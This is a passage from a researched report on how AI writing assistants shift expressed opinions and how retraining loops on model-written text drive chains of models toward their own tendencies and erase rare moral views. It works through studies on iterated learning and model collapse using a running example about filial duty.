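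These experiments measure the opinions people express. Röttger and colleagues recorded writers' views before the model wrote anything and do not report whether those views later changed. They did measure effects on readers. In a follow-up, 7,996 people gave their views before and after reading paragraphs from the main study, and assisted paragraphs shifted those views 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones. In another, 802 people could give part of 20p in real money to a paragraph's writer, who might return some of it with interest. They gave writers of assisted paragraphs 1.56p more on average.

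Both effects were larger for paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across. Where AI had barely changed that impression, assisted paragraphs were no more persuasive than unassisted ones. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself persuades readers. But their measure of distortion includes clarity and informativeness, so the most distorted paragraphs may be the ones with the weakest human versions. A clearer and more informative paragraph would probably persuade more readers regardless of who wrote it.

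### Warnings and other remedies

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to limit the suggestions' effect on attitudes, as similar warnings have helped against misinformation. In their second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards that the suggestions had been biased. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Scientific American).

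Reactive writing may explain why warnings don't help. A warned writer may check each suggestion more carefully and still find that it isn't wrong. The warning also doesn't bring back the ideas the writer would have had if they hadn't been reading the suggestion.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings would get people to correct text from ordinary assistants. Writers in the main study had disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average. So the researchers showed some of 669 new writers a pop-up saying that AI tends to do this. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often people edited the model's text or preferred it to their own.

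One kind of notice does seem to change behaviour. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's autocomplete after seeing an overview of the AI's values, based on its answers to survey questions. This may not protect their opinions, however, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions.

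The alternative is to change the model's output. In a further experiment with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues had models write from bullet points, the input that had produced the most exaggeration. Without any remedy, AI made the writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's stance, the increase was 6.2 points, but this reduction could easily be due to chance.

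A method called reranking worked better. The model writes several candidate paragraphs, and a separate program picks the one whose stance seems closest in strength to the writer's own. The researchers trained two predictors on the ratings from the main study. One, $f_{\text{para}}$, estimates the stance from 0 to 100 that readers will see in a candidate $y$. The other, $f_{\text{bullet}}$, looks at the writer's bullet points $b$ and estimates the stance that readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The program then works out how much further the candidate is from the neutral midpoint of 50:

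$$\delta = |f_{\text{para}}(y)-50| - |f_{\text{bullet}}(b)-50|.$$

The formula multiplies the size of $\delta$ by 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme than the writer and by 0.448 if it is more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme. The program then picks the candidate with the lowest penalty. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would have come across as a 70, and the candidates as 82, 73 and 66. Their values of $\delta$ are 12, 3 and −4, and their penalties are about 8.3, 2.1 and 1.8. The program picks the 66, although the 73 is closer to the writer's view. Since the formula counts only distance from the midpoint, a candidate at 30, on the opposite side of the issue, would get no penalty. The method relies on the bullet points to keep the model on the writer's side of the issue.

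Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without reranking. This is probably because readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find that writer confident and clear, so choosing less extreme paragraphs removed some of what people liked. Reranking reduced the boost that AI gave to perceived confidence and clarity by about 27% each. It would make a company's assistant more faithful, but fewer customers would want it, and Röttger and colleagues doubt that developers will have much incentive to adopt it.

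Bhat and colleagues propose changing the interface instead, so that autocomplete appears only once a writer's direction is clear, and suggestions that might change the topic or stance stay in a sidebar. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. Both approaches fit the account of reactive writing, but these experiments tested neither.

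### How long the changes last

It is not known whether changes in the opinions people hold after co-writing last beyond the end of the experiment. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people after they finished writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had collected baseline answers weeks earlier, but they also measured only short-term effects. An attitude that moves by half a point might drift back by the next day, or it might move further with every email a person writes with an assistant.

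There is some evidence that conversations with a chatbot can have a lasting effect on people's moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports on a chatbot that discussed a morally questionable event with people for about five minutes. It was set up as a neutral ethics coach, but it was instructed to raise low ratings of how immoral the event was and lower high ones. The result may not apply to an email program that finishes sentences, because this chatbot was instructed to change people's ratings.

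A brief effect may be enough for the retraining loop. Even if Marta returns to her original opinion by the next morning, her post is still on the forum, where a crawler can copy it.

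## Why chains of language models converge on the models' own tendencies

Each model in a retraining loop passes on something slightly different from what it received. A model tends to make the same kinds of changes every time, so they push the text in a consistent direction, which random changes would not do. A tendency too small to notice in one answer can therefore become large over many generations.

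Psychologists study this kind of build-up with transmission chains, in which each participant receives the previous one's output and passes on their own version, as in the game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett described such experiments in 1932, in which people retold stories from memory. When participants have to infer something from examples, such as the rules of a language, researchers call the process iterated learning.

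### Where a chain of learners ends

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before any data arrive. After seeing data $d$, the learner gives each hypothesis a new probability, called the posterior:

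$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

Here $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The learner picks one hypothesis at random, according to the posterior probabilities, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. As the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds $h$ approaches the prior probability $P(h)$, whatever data the first learner saw.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data that this learner produces then have probability $P(d)$, so the next learner picks $h$ with probability

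$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h).$$

Once the learners' hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, they therefore stay that way. By a standard theorem about random processes, the chain will approach this state wherever it starts, provided learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other. Intuitively, this happens because the prior acts at every step, while the starting data enter the chain only once.

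Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for a learner to adopt. For a language model, that would include its earlier training text, post-training and network design.

Suppose a series of models learn what share of advice posts tell people in Marta's position to put their own lives first. Their prior is a Beta distribution, a curve over shares from 0 to 1, with mean 0.8 and weight 10. Each model therefore reasons as though it had already seen ten posts, eight of them in favour. The first model sees 40 human posts, of which 20 are in favour, so its estimate averages $(8+20)/(10+40)=0.56$. It writes 40 posts at about that share for the next model, which does the same. On average each model closes 10/50, or 20%, of the remaining gap, and the share after $n$ generations is

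$$0.8-0.3\times 0.8^{\,n}.$$

That gives 0.61 after two generations, 0.70 after five and 0.77 after ten. More data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If each model saw 990 posts instead of 40, it would close only 1% of the gap, and the share after ten generations would be 0.53.

These figures are averages over many chains. A single chain keeps fluctuating around 0.8, with a long-run standard deviation of 0.12, and about one model in fifty would have a share below one half. The minority view shrinks to about a fifth of the posts but doesn't disappear.

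### When learners choose the most probable hypothesis

The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior and one way of learning, know how the data were produced, and see only the previous learner's output. If some hypotheses never produce data that could suggest any other, a chain that reaches one of them stays there, and the starting data permanently affect the outcome. The starting mix of hypotheses can also matter if each learner learns from several predecessors and then settles on a single hypothesis.

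The result also changes if learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random. In the worked case, the prior peaks at 0.875, a little above its mean of 0.8. A chain of models that always choose the most probable share drifts toward the peak instead of the mean. The long-run spread also narrows, with the standard deviation falling from 0.12 to 0.08.

Griffiths and Kalish describe a case in which the difference is much larger. Learners choose between two languages, and their prior gives the first a probability of 60%. Each learner gets one example. Half of the possible examples fit both languages equally well, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. Learners who sample end up with the first language 60% of the time, as the theorem requires. Learners who choose the most probable language end up with the first about 95% of the time, because they pick it whenever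 the example fits both. The outcome would be the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a slight preference can have the same effect as a strong one.

Language models partly resemble both kinds of learner. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can count as choosing the most probable hypothesis. But a language model learns a set of probabilities and samples its answers from them, so minority answers still appear. They become rarer when the temperature (the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words) is low, and often after post-training.

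### Chains that reveal a prior

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the theory on people. Each participant learned how one quantity depended on another, then passed their answers to the next person, who learned from them. Whatever relation the first person saw, the chains tended to end with a straight line, with both quantities rising together.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the theorem to find out GPT-4's priors. If a chain ends at the learner's prior, running one should reveal that prior. They did not retrain the model, so information passed between steps only through the prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question.

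In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads. A program then flipped a simulated coin with that chance ten times and gave GPT-4 the new results for its next estimate. The chains started from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, and most ended near 0% or 100%, much as they do with people. GPT-4's prior here has a peak at each end, so it splits the chains, unlike the single-peaked prior in the worked case, which draws them all to the same region. If a model had a two-peaked prior like this on a moral question, the average over many chains could stay at 50% while nearly every chain became one-sided.

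Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether GPT-4 uses the priors that the chains found. They used the priors from chains about causes and effects to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions. When a cause prevented an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the answers, against 0.72 for a prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely. When a cause produced an effect, the correlations were closer, at 0.86 and 0.85 respectively. On this evidence the method works, but for some questions the prior has so little influence on any single answer that it takes a chain to detect it.

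### Attractors in chains of retellings

A prior over posts is harder to define than a prior over estimates, because an estimate is one number and a post has a tone, a length and an argument. Perez, Kovač and colleagues avoided this problem in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) by measuring where chains of text end up, without assuming that models have priors. They borrowed the idea of a cultural attractor from research on how human culture changes. An attractor is a form that repeated retelling tends to produce from many different starting points.

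The researchers chose 20 human-written texts and gave each to a model with one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue the original. Another copy of the model received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They used six models, including GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and ran five chains for every combination of text, instruction and model, for a total of 1,800. Software scored each text for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

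To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}.$$

A slope $s$ of 0 means that the starting text makes no difference to the final score, and a slope close to 1 means that most of the initial differences remain. Repeatedly putting the final score back into the equation leads to the attractor's position, $I/(1-s)$, and the attractor's strength is $1-s$. In the worked example with the 40 posts, the line after ten generations would be $0.714+0.107\times\text{initial}$, which puts the attractor at 0.8 with a strength of 0.89.

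Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The definition is easy to meet, since even a slope of 0.95 qualifies, so the differences in strength are more informative. "Continue" produced stronger attractors than "take inspiration", which produced stronger ones than "rephrase". A model that has to preserve a text's meaning takes most of its output from the text, while a model that only has to continue it must supply the content itself. In the worked case, an open-ended instruction would be like showing the learner fewer examples. Perez and colleagues confirmed the pattern in further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed. If the same holds for moral text, asking a chatbot to tidy a post about filial duty would preserve more of the writer's view than asking for a new post on the same theme.

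Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell to near zero within a few steps. Developers train models to avoid rude and harmful language, so a toxic passage is likely to become milder at each step and unlikely to become toxic again. The researchers compared two models before and after this post-training. The attractor was already near zero before it, possibly because developers had filtered the pretraining text. Post-training seemed to make the pull stronger. A chain would probably remove the insults from a post that calls Marta's brother a selfish parasite, but the toxicity score doesn't measure whether it would also remove the claim that he has wronged her.

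Tests of single answers can be misleading about how chains behave. With the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model after one step, but after nine steps the Llama model's texts were much less toxic. The straight-line method can also be misleading, because it looks for only one attractor. The positivity scores of both Llama models clustered around two values, and the method may place the attractor between them, where few texts are.

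In other chain experiments, people passed on negative information better than positive, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that didn't. In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories from such experiments, and according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of research methods, language models showed many of the same biases. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports instead that the emotional tone of retold stories stayed stable. Both results could be right. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted how much of the original survived, while the later study also included what the retellers added, so cheerful additions could have offset the negative details that were kept.

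### Convergence with and without retraining

No model learned anything during these chains of retellings, or during a similar experiment with pictures. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected a model that draws pictures from text to one that describes pictures in up to 50 words. Each description became the prompt for the next picture. They started from 100 deliberately varied prompts, used seven temperature settings and ran each of the 700 loops for 100 rounds.

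The pictures quickly lost their original subjects and ended up resembling stock photography, with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. One loop began with a prime minister trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. Higher temperatures made the steps more varied but led to similar final images. The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, but the number is weak evidence of convergence because the sorting method would divide any collection into groups. The resemblance between loops with unrelated starting points is better evidence.

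In *Visual elevator music*, a commentary on the experiment, Elgammal (2026) stresses that the loss came before any retraining, which he expects would amplify it. He also accepts that switching between words and pictures loses detail whether a person or a machine does it. This makes the loop a poor guide to moral text, which doesn't have to pass through a picture. A picture can show a tired man at a desk, but it can hardly show that the peace deal is fragile, let alone whether he is right to want it.

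In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had Llama 2 write 50,000 passages, trained it on them, had the trained model write another 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Each round of training started from the original Llama 2, so every learner had the same prior and only the text passed down the chain, as in the theorem. They repeated the experiment with a Mistral model.

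One of their measures was how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, with higher scores being better. Chains that began with ordinary human text scored 0.41 at the start, rose to 0.47 after three generations and fell to 0.31 after ten. Chains that began with artificially regular text started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. Two quite different starting points therefore led to nearly the same score, as the theorem predicts for learners who share a prior. But these are only two starting points, and the score for the chains that began with human text was still falling quickly at the end, so the chains may not have settled near these scores.

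The result changed when the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that did best on tests of whether a reader could recover and use their content. The score after ten generations was then 0.48. Discarding 30% at random made no difference. People also select, because they post only some of the answers a chatbot gives them. If they mostly post clear answers, this may preserve clarity without preserving any particular moral view. Their own opinions affect what the next model learns if they post answers they agree with.

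### The missing experiment on moral verdicts

All these experiments measured style, structure, tone or subject matter, and no published chain experiment seems to have tracked moral verdicts. A chain can converge on tone without converging on a verdict. After 50 retellings, every post about Marta might be gentle, fluent and hopeful, while the verdict in half of them was still that she should move in with her father.

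A few studies come close to testing this. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told models to make their answers more moral, and performance settled after several rounds. The repeated instruction drove the change, so the result doesn't show where a model would go without one. *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation* used a chain of people to examine how positively participants described their own group and another group. Describing a group positively is an evaluation, but not a judgment about what anyone ought to do.

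Researchers could easily run a direct test by starting chains from posts that score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on how much Marta owes her father, having readers score every version, and fitting a line as Perez and colleagues did. A slope near 1 would mean that writers' positions survive retelling, and a slope near 0 that the model's own position replaces them.

It isn't obvious which result to expect. If every step exaggerated the position it received, as the assistants tested by Röttger and colleagues did, posts would move towards the two ends of the scale, much as in the coin-flip chains, instead of converging on one verdict. But those assistants had a writer's stated position to follow, and in a long chain no writer restates it.

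### Adding people or other models

In the theorem, all learners are alike, but moral text on the web passes through several companies' models and through people. To extend the worked case to this mix, suppose models and people take turns, and people's prior has a mean of 0.4 and the same weight of 10 as the models' prior. The chain settles between the two priors, with an average share of 0.62 after a model's turn and 0.58 after a person's. Learners who are harder to persuade have more influence on where the chain settles, so if people's prior has a weight of 40, the averages fall to 0.53 and 0.47.

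Models seem to differ in how strongly their own tendencies persist when they interact with other models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a proposition and the other opposing it. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies ended up in a region characteristic of that model, by a numerical measure of text similarity. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A mixed chain may therefore end closer to one model's tendencies than to the average of them all. However, a debate differs from a chain because both models stay in the conversation and can keep defending their side.

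People can have more influence than a model. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs learn made-up words for coloured shapes and use them to tell each other which picture to choose. Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of Llama 3 70B, and 15 were a person and a model. The model pairs' languages were less varied than the human pairs', and the mixed pairs' languages ended up closer to the human pairs'. But the people in this game had to produce words themselves and were shown whether their partner had understood, whereas someone who posts a chatbot's advice need not write anything and may never find out whether it helped the reader.

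Röttger and colleagues found that people often leave a model's text unedited. In the worked case, a person who posts a model's text unchanged has a weight of zero, so the chain settles where it would with models alone. People who write their own posts affect the chain even if they never read the model's. If ten of the 40 posts given to each model came from people who were evenly divided, and the other 30 from the previous model, the average share would settle at 0.65 instead of 0.8.

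## How retraining on model output removes rare views

A rare moral view can disappear from a retraining loop even if no model is biased against it. Each model learns from a limited number of texts, and sometimes none of them happens to express that view. Such losses are part of model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made that term widely known. It defines early collapse as the stage when a model starts to lose rare content, and late collapse as the stage when the model's output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

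### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one, sampling error, arises because a model trains on a finite number of texts, and it would disappear with unlimited text.

Another source of error is limited expressive power, where a model is too simple to represent its data, however much data it has. The paper's example is fitting one bell curve to data with two peaks. Suppose half the writers on Marta's question put what she owes her father at 2 out of 10, and the other half put it at 8. The best single bell curve is centred at 5, with a standard deviation of 3. About a quarter of the posts from a model limited to that curve would score between 4 and 6, where there are no human posts. Without other errors, this damage happens only once, because the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly.

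The remaining source is imperfect learning. Even with enough text and a flexible enough model, training may not find the best settings. For instance, it may learn frequent patterns first and stop before learning a rare one.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next model trained on these continuations and wrote its own. When they kept none of the original text in the training data, later models predicted real Wikipedia text clearly worse than the first one did. When they kept a random 10% of it, the decline was minor, although these models also trained for twice as long.

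Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so their method already favoured common content.

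### Losing a view by chance

Suppose 1% of posts on Marta's question argue that the youngest child owes the care because the youngest inherits the house. A new model learns from a random sample of 100 posts. The probability that none of them expresses this view is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. In that case, a model that reproduces the shares in its sample never expresses the view, and later models trained only on its output can't learn it.

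Diversity can be measured as the probability $H$ that two randomly chosen posts express different views. If each model learns from $n$ posts, the expected diversity of the next generation is

$$E[H_{t+1}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)H_t.$$

Diversity falls by an average fraction of $1/n$ per generation because any two posts by the new model have a $1/n$ chance of copying the same post in its sample of $n$ posts, in which case they must agree. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two posts by the old model. With 100 posts, the average fall is 1% per generation, and diversity takes 69 generations to halve.

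Rare views can disappear much faster than this average suggests. Suppose one view accounts for 80% of posts and twenty others for 1% each. After one generation, expected diversity has fallen only from 0.358 to 0.354, but about seven of the twenty rare views are gone.

Geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. *Population genetics* (2024) explains that each generation is a random sample of the one before, and one gene variant eventually takes over even though none has an advantage. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) notes that the loss of diversity in language models can be understood in the same way. A variant's chance of taking over equals its initial share, so the view about the youngest child has a 1% chance of becoming the only view and a 99% chance of disappearing. Its expected share stays at 1%, so chance narrows the range of opinion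 without favouring any side.

A larger sample is less likely to miss the 1% view, but it can still miss rarer ones. In a sample of 10,000 posts, a view found in one post in 10,000 again has a 0.37 chance of being absent.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, use the same model to argue that total collapse is no practical threat. The expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. This is a good answer to the fear that models will end up repeating one thing, but it is less reassuring about particular moral views, because rare views disappear long before total collapse. A moral view's survival depends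 on how many independent texts address the question, and in a small language there might be a few hundred.

### Losing a view through the temperature setting

Models can also lose a view when they write. At temperature $T$, a model with probabilities $p_i$ for the next token uses these probabilities instead:

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first token of a model's reply to Marta decides its stance, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "no" falls to $0.01/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 1.2%. If the next model learns these new probabilities exactly and also writes at 0.5, "no" falls to 0.015%. More training text wouldn't prevent this loss, because it isn't caused by chance.

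The calculation assumes that a single token, such as yes or no, decides the stance. A low temperature favours common wordings, which don't always express the most common opinions. If the majority view has nine possible openings and the minority view has one, all equally likely, the split stays at 90/10. If the majority view has ninety openings at 1% each and the minority view always opens with the same slogan, a temperature of 0.5 raises the minority from 10% to about 53%. Chatbots may be closer to the yes-or-no case, because post-training often makes one kind of reply much more probable than the rest.

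Xie and Hu (2026) warn in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that other sampling settings have a similar effect. Many systems choose only among the few most probable tokens, which removes unlikely continuations from text that may become the next training set.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

In much of the early work on collapse, each model's output replaced all previous data. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on test stories rose with each generation, and faster at a sampling temperature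 of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when the replacement collections grew at the same rate.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that error stays bounded when data accumulate. Similar reasoning applies to moral views. Suppose a pool starts with 100 human posts, and each model learns from the whole pool and adds 100 more. When the pool holds $i$ batches, the newest makes up only $1/i$ of it, and its chance errors multiply expected diversity by $1-1/(100i^2)$. Over any number of generations, these losses total at most about 0.6%, compared with 1% in every generation if each batch replaces the last.

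Accumulation is much weaker protection against a consistent bias. If models write at a temperature of 0.5 in the yes-or-no case, the minority answer falls to 1.2% of the pool after nine generations of accumulation, compared with one generation of replacement. Accumulation keeps all the human posts in the pool, but by then they make up only a tenth of it.

A lasting difference between human and synthetic data is also central to Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They prove, for a simplified kind of model, that when even 1% of the data is synthetic, a larger data set may eventually stop improving the model. With very large data sets, the extra error that remains is approximately

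$$p^2\times\text{mismatch},$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and the mismatch measures how far synthetic data differs from real data. In the earlier example, people were evenly divided on whether Marta should put her own life first, while models favoured it 80% of the time. If models write 1% of the posts, a new model will put support at 50.3%, however many posts it reads. If they write half, it will say 65%.

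Training on 1% synthetic data causes only a ten-thousandth of the error that entirely synthetic data would, because the error depends on the square of the synthetic share. The 1% result is also compatible with the case for accumulation, since error can stop growing without ever falling to the level that human data alone would allow. Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models are generally harmed more when the mismatch is large, although models that are very large relative to their data may be harmed less.

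The TinyStories result is limited evidence about moral opinion because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "real" data was already synthetic, and because average error is a poor measure of what happens to rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces is more informative. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Similarly, the main positions on filial duty might survive while the view about the youngest child disappears.

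Later theoretical work examines what can replace a supply of human text. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that when models train only on synthetic data, the amount of data must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations to avoid collapse, and faster still if each step is biased. If the amount doubles each generation, the error in estimating an average never exceeds twice the first model's error. If the amount stays fixed, the error is ten times as large after ten generations. Ott (2025), in the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, proves for similar simple cases that individual chains of models almost certainly collapse unless the data grows quickly enough or earlier data stays in use.

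*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) extends the theory to many models that learn from each other. A model stays stable if all its sources can be traced back to a stable source, such as human data. It collapses if any source is a model that learns only from itself, or a group of models that learn only from each other, even if the other sources supply human text. A model that never updates also counts as a stable source, but it may already lack the rare views.

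### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. The table shows how each one applies to posts about filial duty.

| Model collapse means that… | With posts about filial duty |
|---|---|
| average error rises catastrophically | a model becomes useless at predicting what people write |
| average error rises at all | a model predicts human posts slightly worse than one trained only on them |
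| average error grows without limit | predictions get worse over the generations and never level off |
| variety shrinks towards zero | nearly every post gives the same answer |
| extra data helps less than expected | doubling the number of posts improves the model less than it would with human posts |
| a main group disappears or merges with another | two large camps blur into a compromise that nobody held |
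| rare examples disappear | no post says that the youngest child owes the care |
| invented examples appear | posts appeal to a custom that no community has |

Whether the Wikipedia experiment shows collapse depends on the definition. By Schaeffer and colleagues' reading, error rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They say this result meets the definition based on models inventing content, but not those based on error growing without limit, main groups disappearing or rare examples being lost. Their judgement about rare examples is debatable, because a shift towards text to which the first model assigned a high probability could be a sign of such a loss.

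Researchers have even disagreed about the same graph. In one series of image models, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that collapse can be avoided.

Xie and Hu write in their review that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions unlikely because they expect developers to keep adding human and synthetic data and to improve its quality, which should prevent runaway error. They still forecast that models will lose rare content, but don't know how much or how quickly. For moral opinion, this loss matters more than average error, because a model can be fluent and accurate on most questions and still have lost every unusual view of them.

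### How much synthetic text it takes

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested different shares of synthetic text in training data. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh small model on texts from a growing pool, then added 4,000 texts to the pool, some written by the model and the rest by people. They measured how much the models' texts differed from one another in meaning and had another model rate their quality.

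On one large collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one new text in sixteen was synthetic. The losses were larger at an eighth and larger again at a quarter, but stayed about the same from a half upwards. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity, while another lost little of either. On Wikipedia, the losses were largest at intermediate shares of synthetic text, perhaps because of how the models' biases interacted with the human text. A share that is safe for one kind of writing may therefore be harmful for another.

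Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for web pages in August 2026 is close to the share at which the tweets clearly deteriorated, but a share of web pages isn't a share of training text. Kovač and colleagues fine-tuned models of under two billion parameters on short texts, which is very different from pretraining a large model.

To find out why the collections differed, the study ran chains on 800 smaller groups of texts. Groups with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more, and groups with higher-quality writing lost less. The properties of human text from one site had little influence on what models wrote in the style of another. Moral argument on a forum could therefore narrow while encyclopedia articles on the same issues kept their range.

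The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of human data as the standard remedy. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cautions that adding a small, fixed share of human data may not be enough, so the 10% that limited the damage in the Wikipedia experiment is not a general rule.

### When someone selects the output

People and companies usually choose which model output to publish or train on. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study this selection mathematically in a retraining loop with no new human text. If every choice follows the same preference, the model's output narrows to whatever scores highest. If the choices switch at random between two preferences, the output can settle into a stable mixture. Suppose people who stress a parent's claims make 30% of the choices and people who stress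 Marta's freedom make 70%. If each group gives little support to the other's favourite answers, the two groups' favourites end up making up close to 30% and 70% of the output.

Views that neither group ranks near the top still disappear. Small groups also have less protection if their choices sometimes reinforce the other side's favourite. Let $q$ be a group's share of the choices, and let $\kappa$ limit how strongly those choices reinforce the other side's favourite relative to its own. The group's favourite then keeps a long-run share of at least

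$$\frac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

provided this is positive. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, a group that makes 30% of the choices is sure of at least 22%. A group that makes 5% of them has no guarantee at all.

### From words to moral views

Much of this theory concerns things that are easy to count, such as words. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which translation systems trained repeatedly on their own output, and the French word *présidentes* (female presidents) disappeared. A moral view has no single wording, so it can survive the loss of any particular phrase. It can also disappear while every word needed to express it remains common.

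A language model can also construct a view it has never read. If its training text includes the ideas that people should repay what they receive and that parents give their children a great deal, it can argue that children owe their parents care. It is less likely to work out that this duty falls to the youngest child, because that rule depends on a custom about houses. In the sampling calculation, a view never returns once it is missing, but in practice views that follow from familiar principles are probably less likely to be permanently lost than views tied to one community's way of life.

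*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that data passed through generations of learners can settle into a well-structured form instead of degrading. A language with fewer irregular forms may be easier to learn and still express everything it did before, but a moral debate that loses a minority view loses some of its content.

The closest evidence on social judgements is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). They trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 occupations, then on biographies it wrote, for five generations. They measured how unequally the model recognised the occupations of men and women. When it completed the openings of human biographies, this gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in one generation and to 19.4 after five. When it wrote whole biographies from three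 examples, the score peaked at 18.8 and then fell to 13.5.

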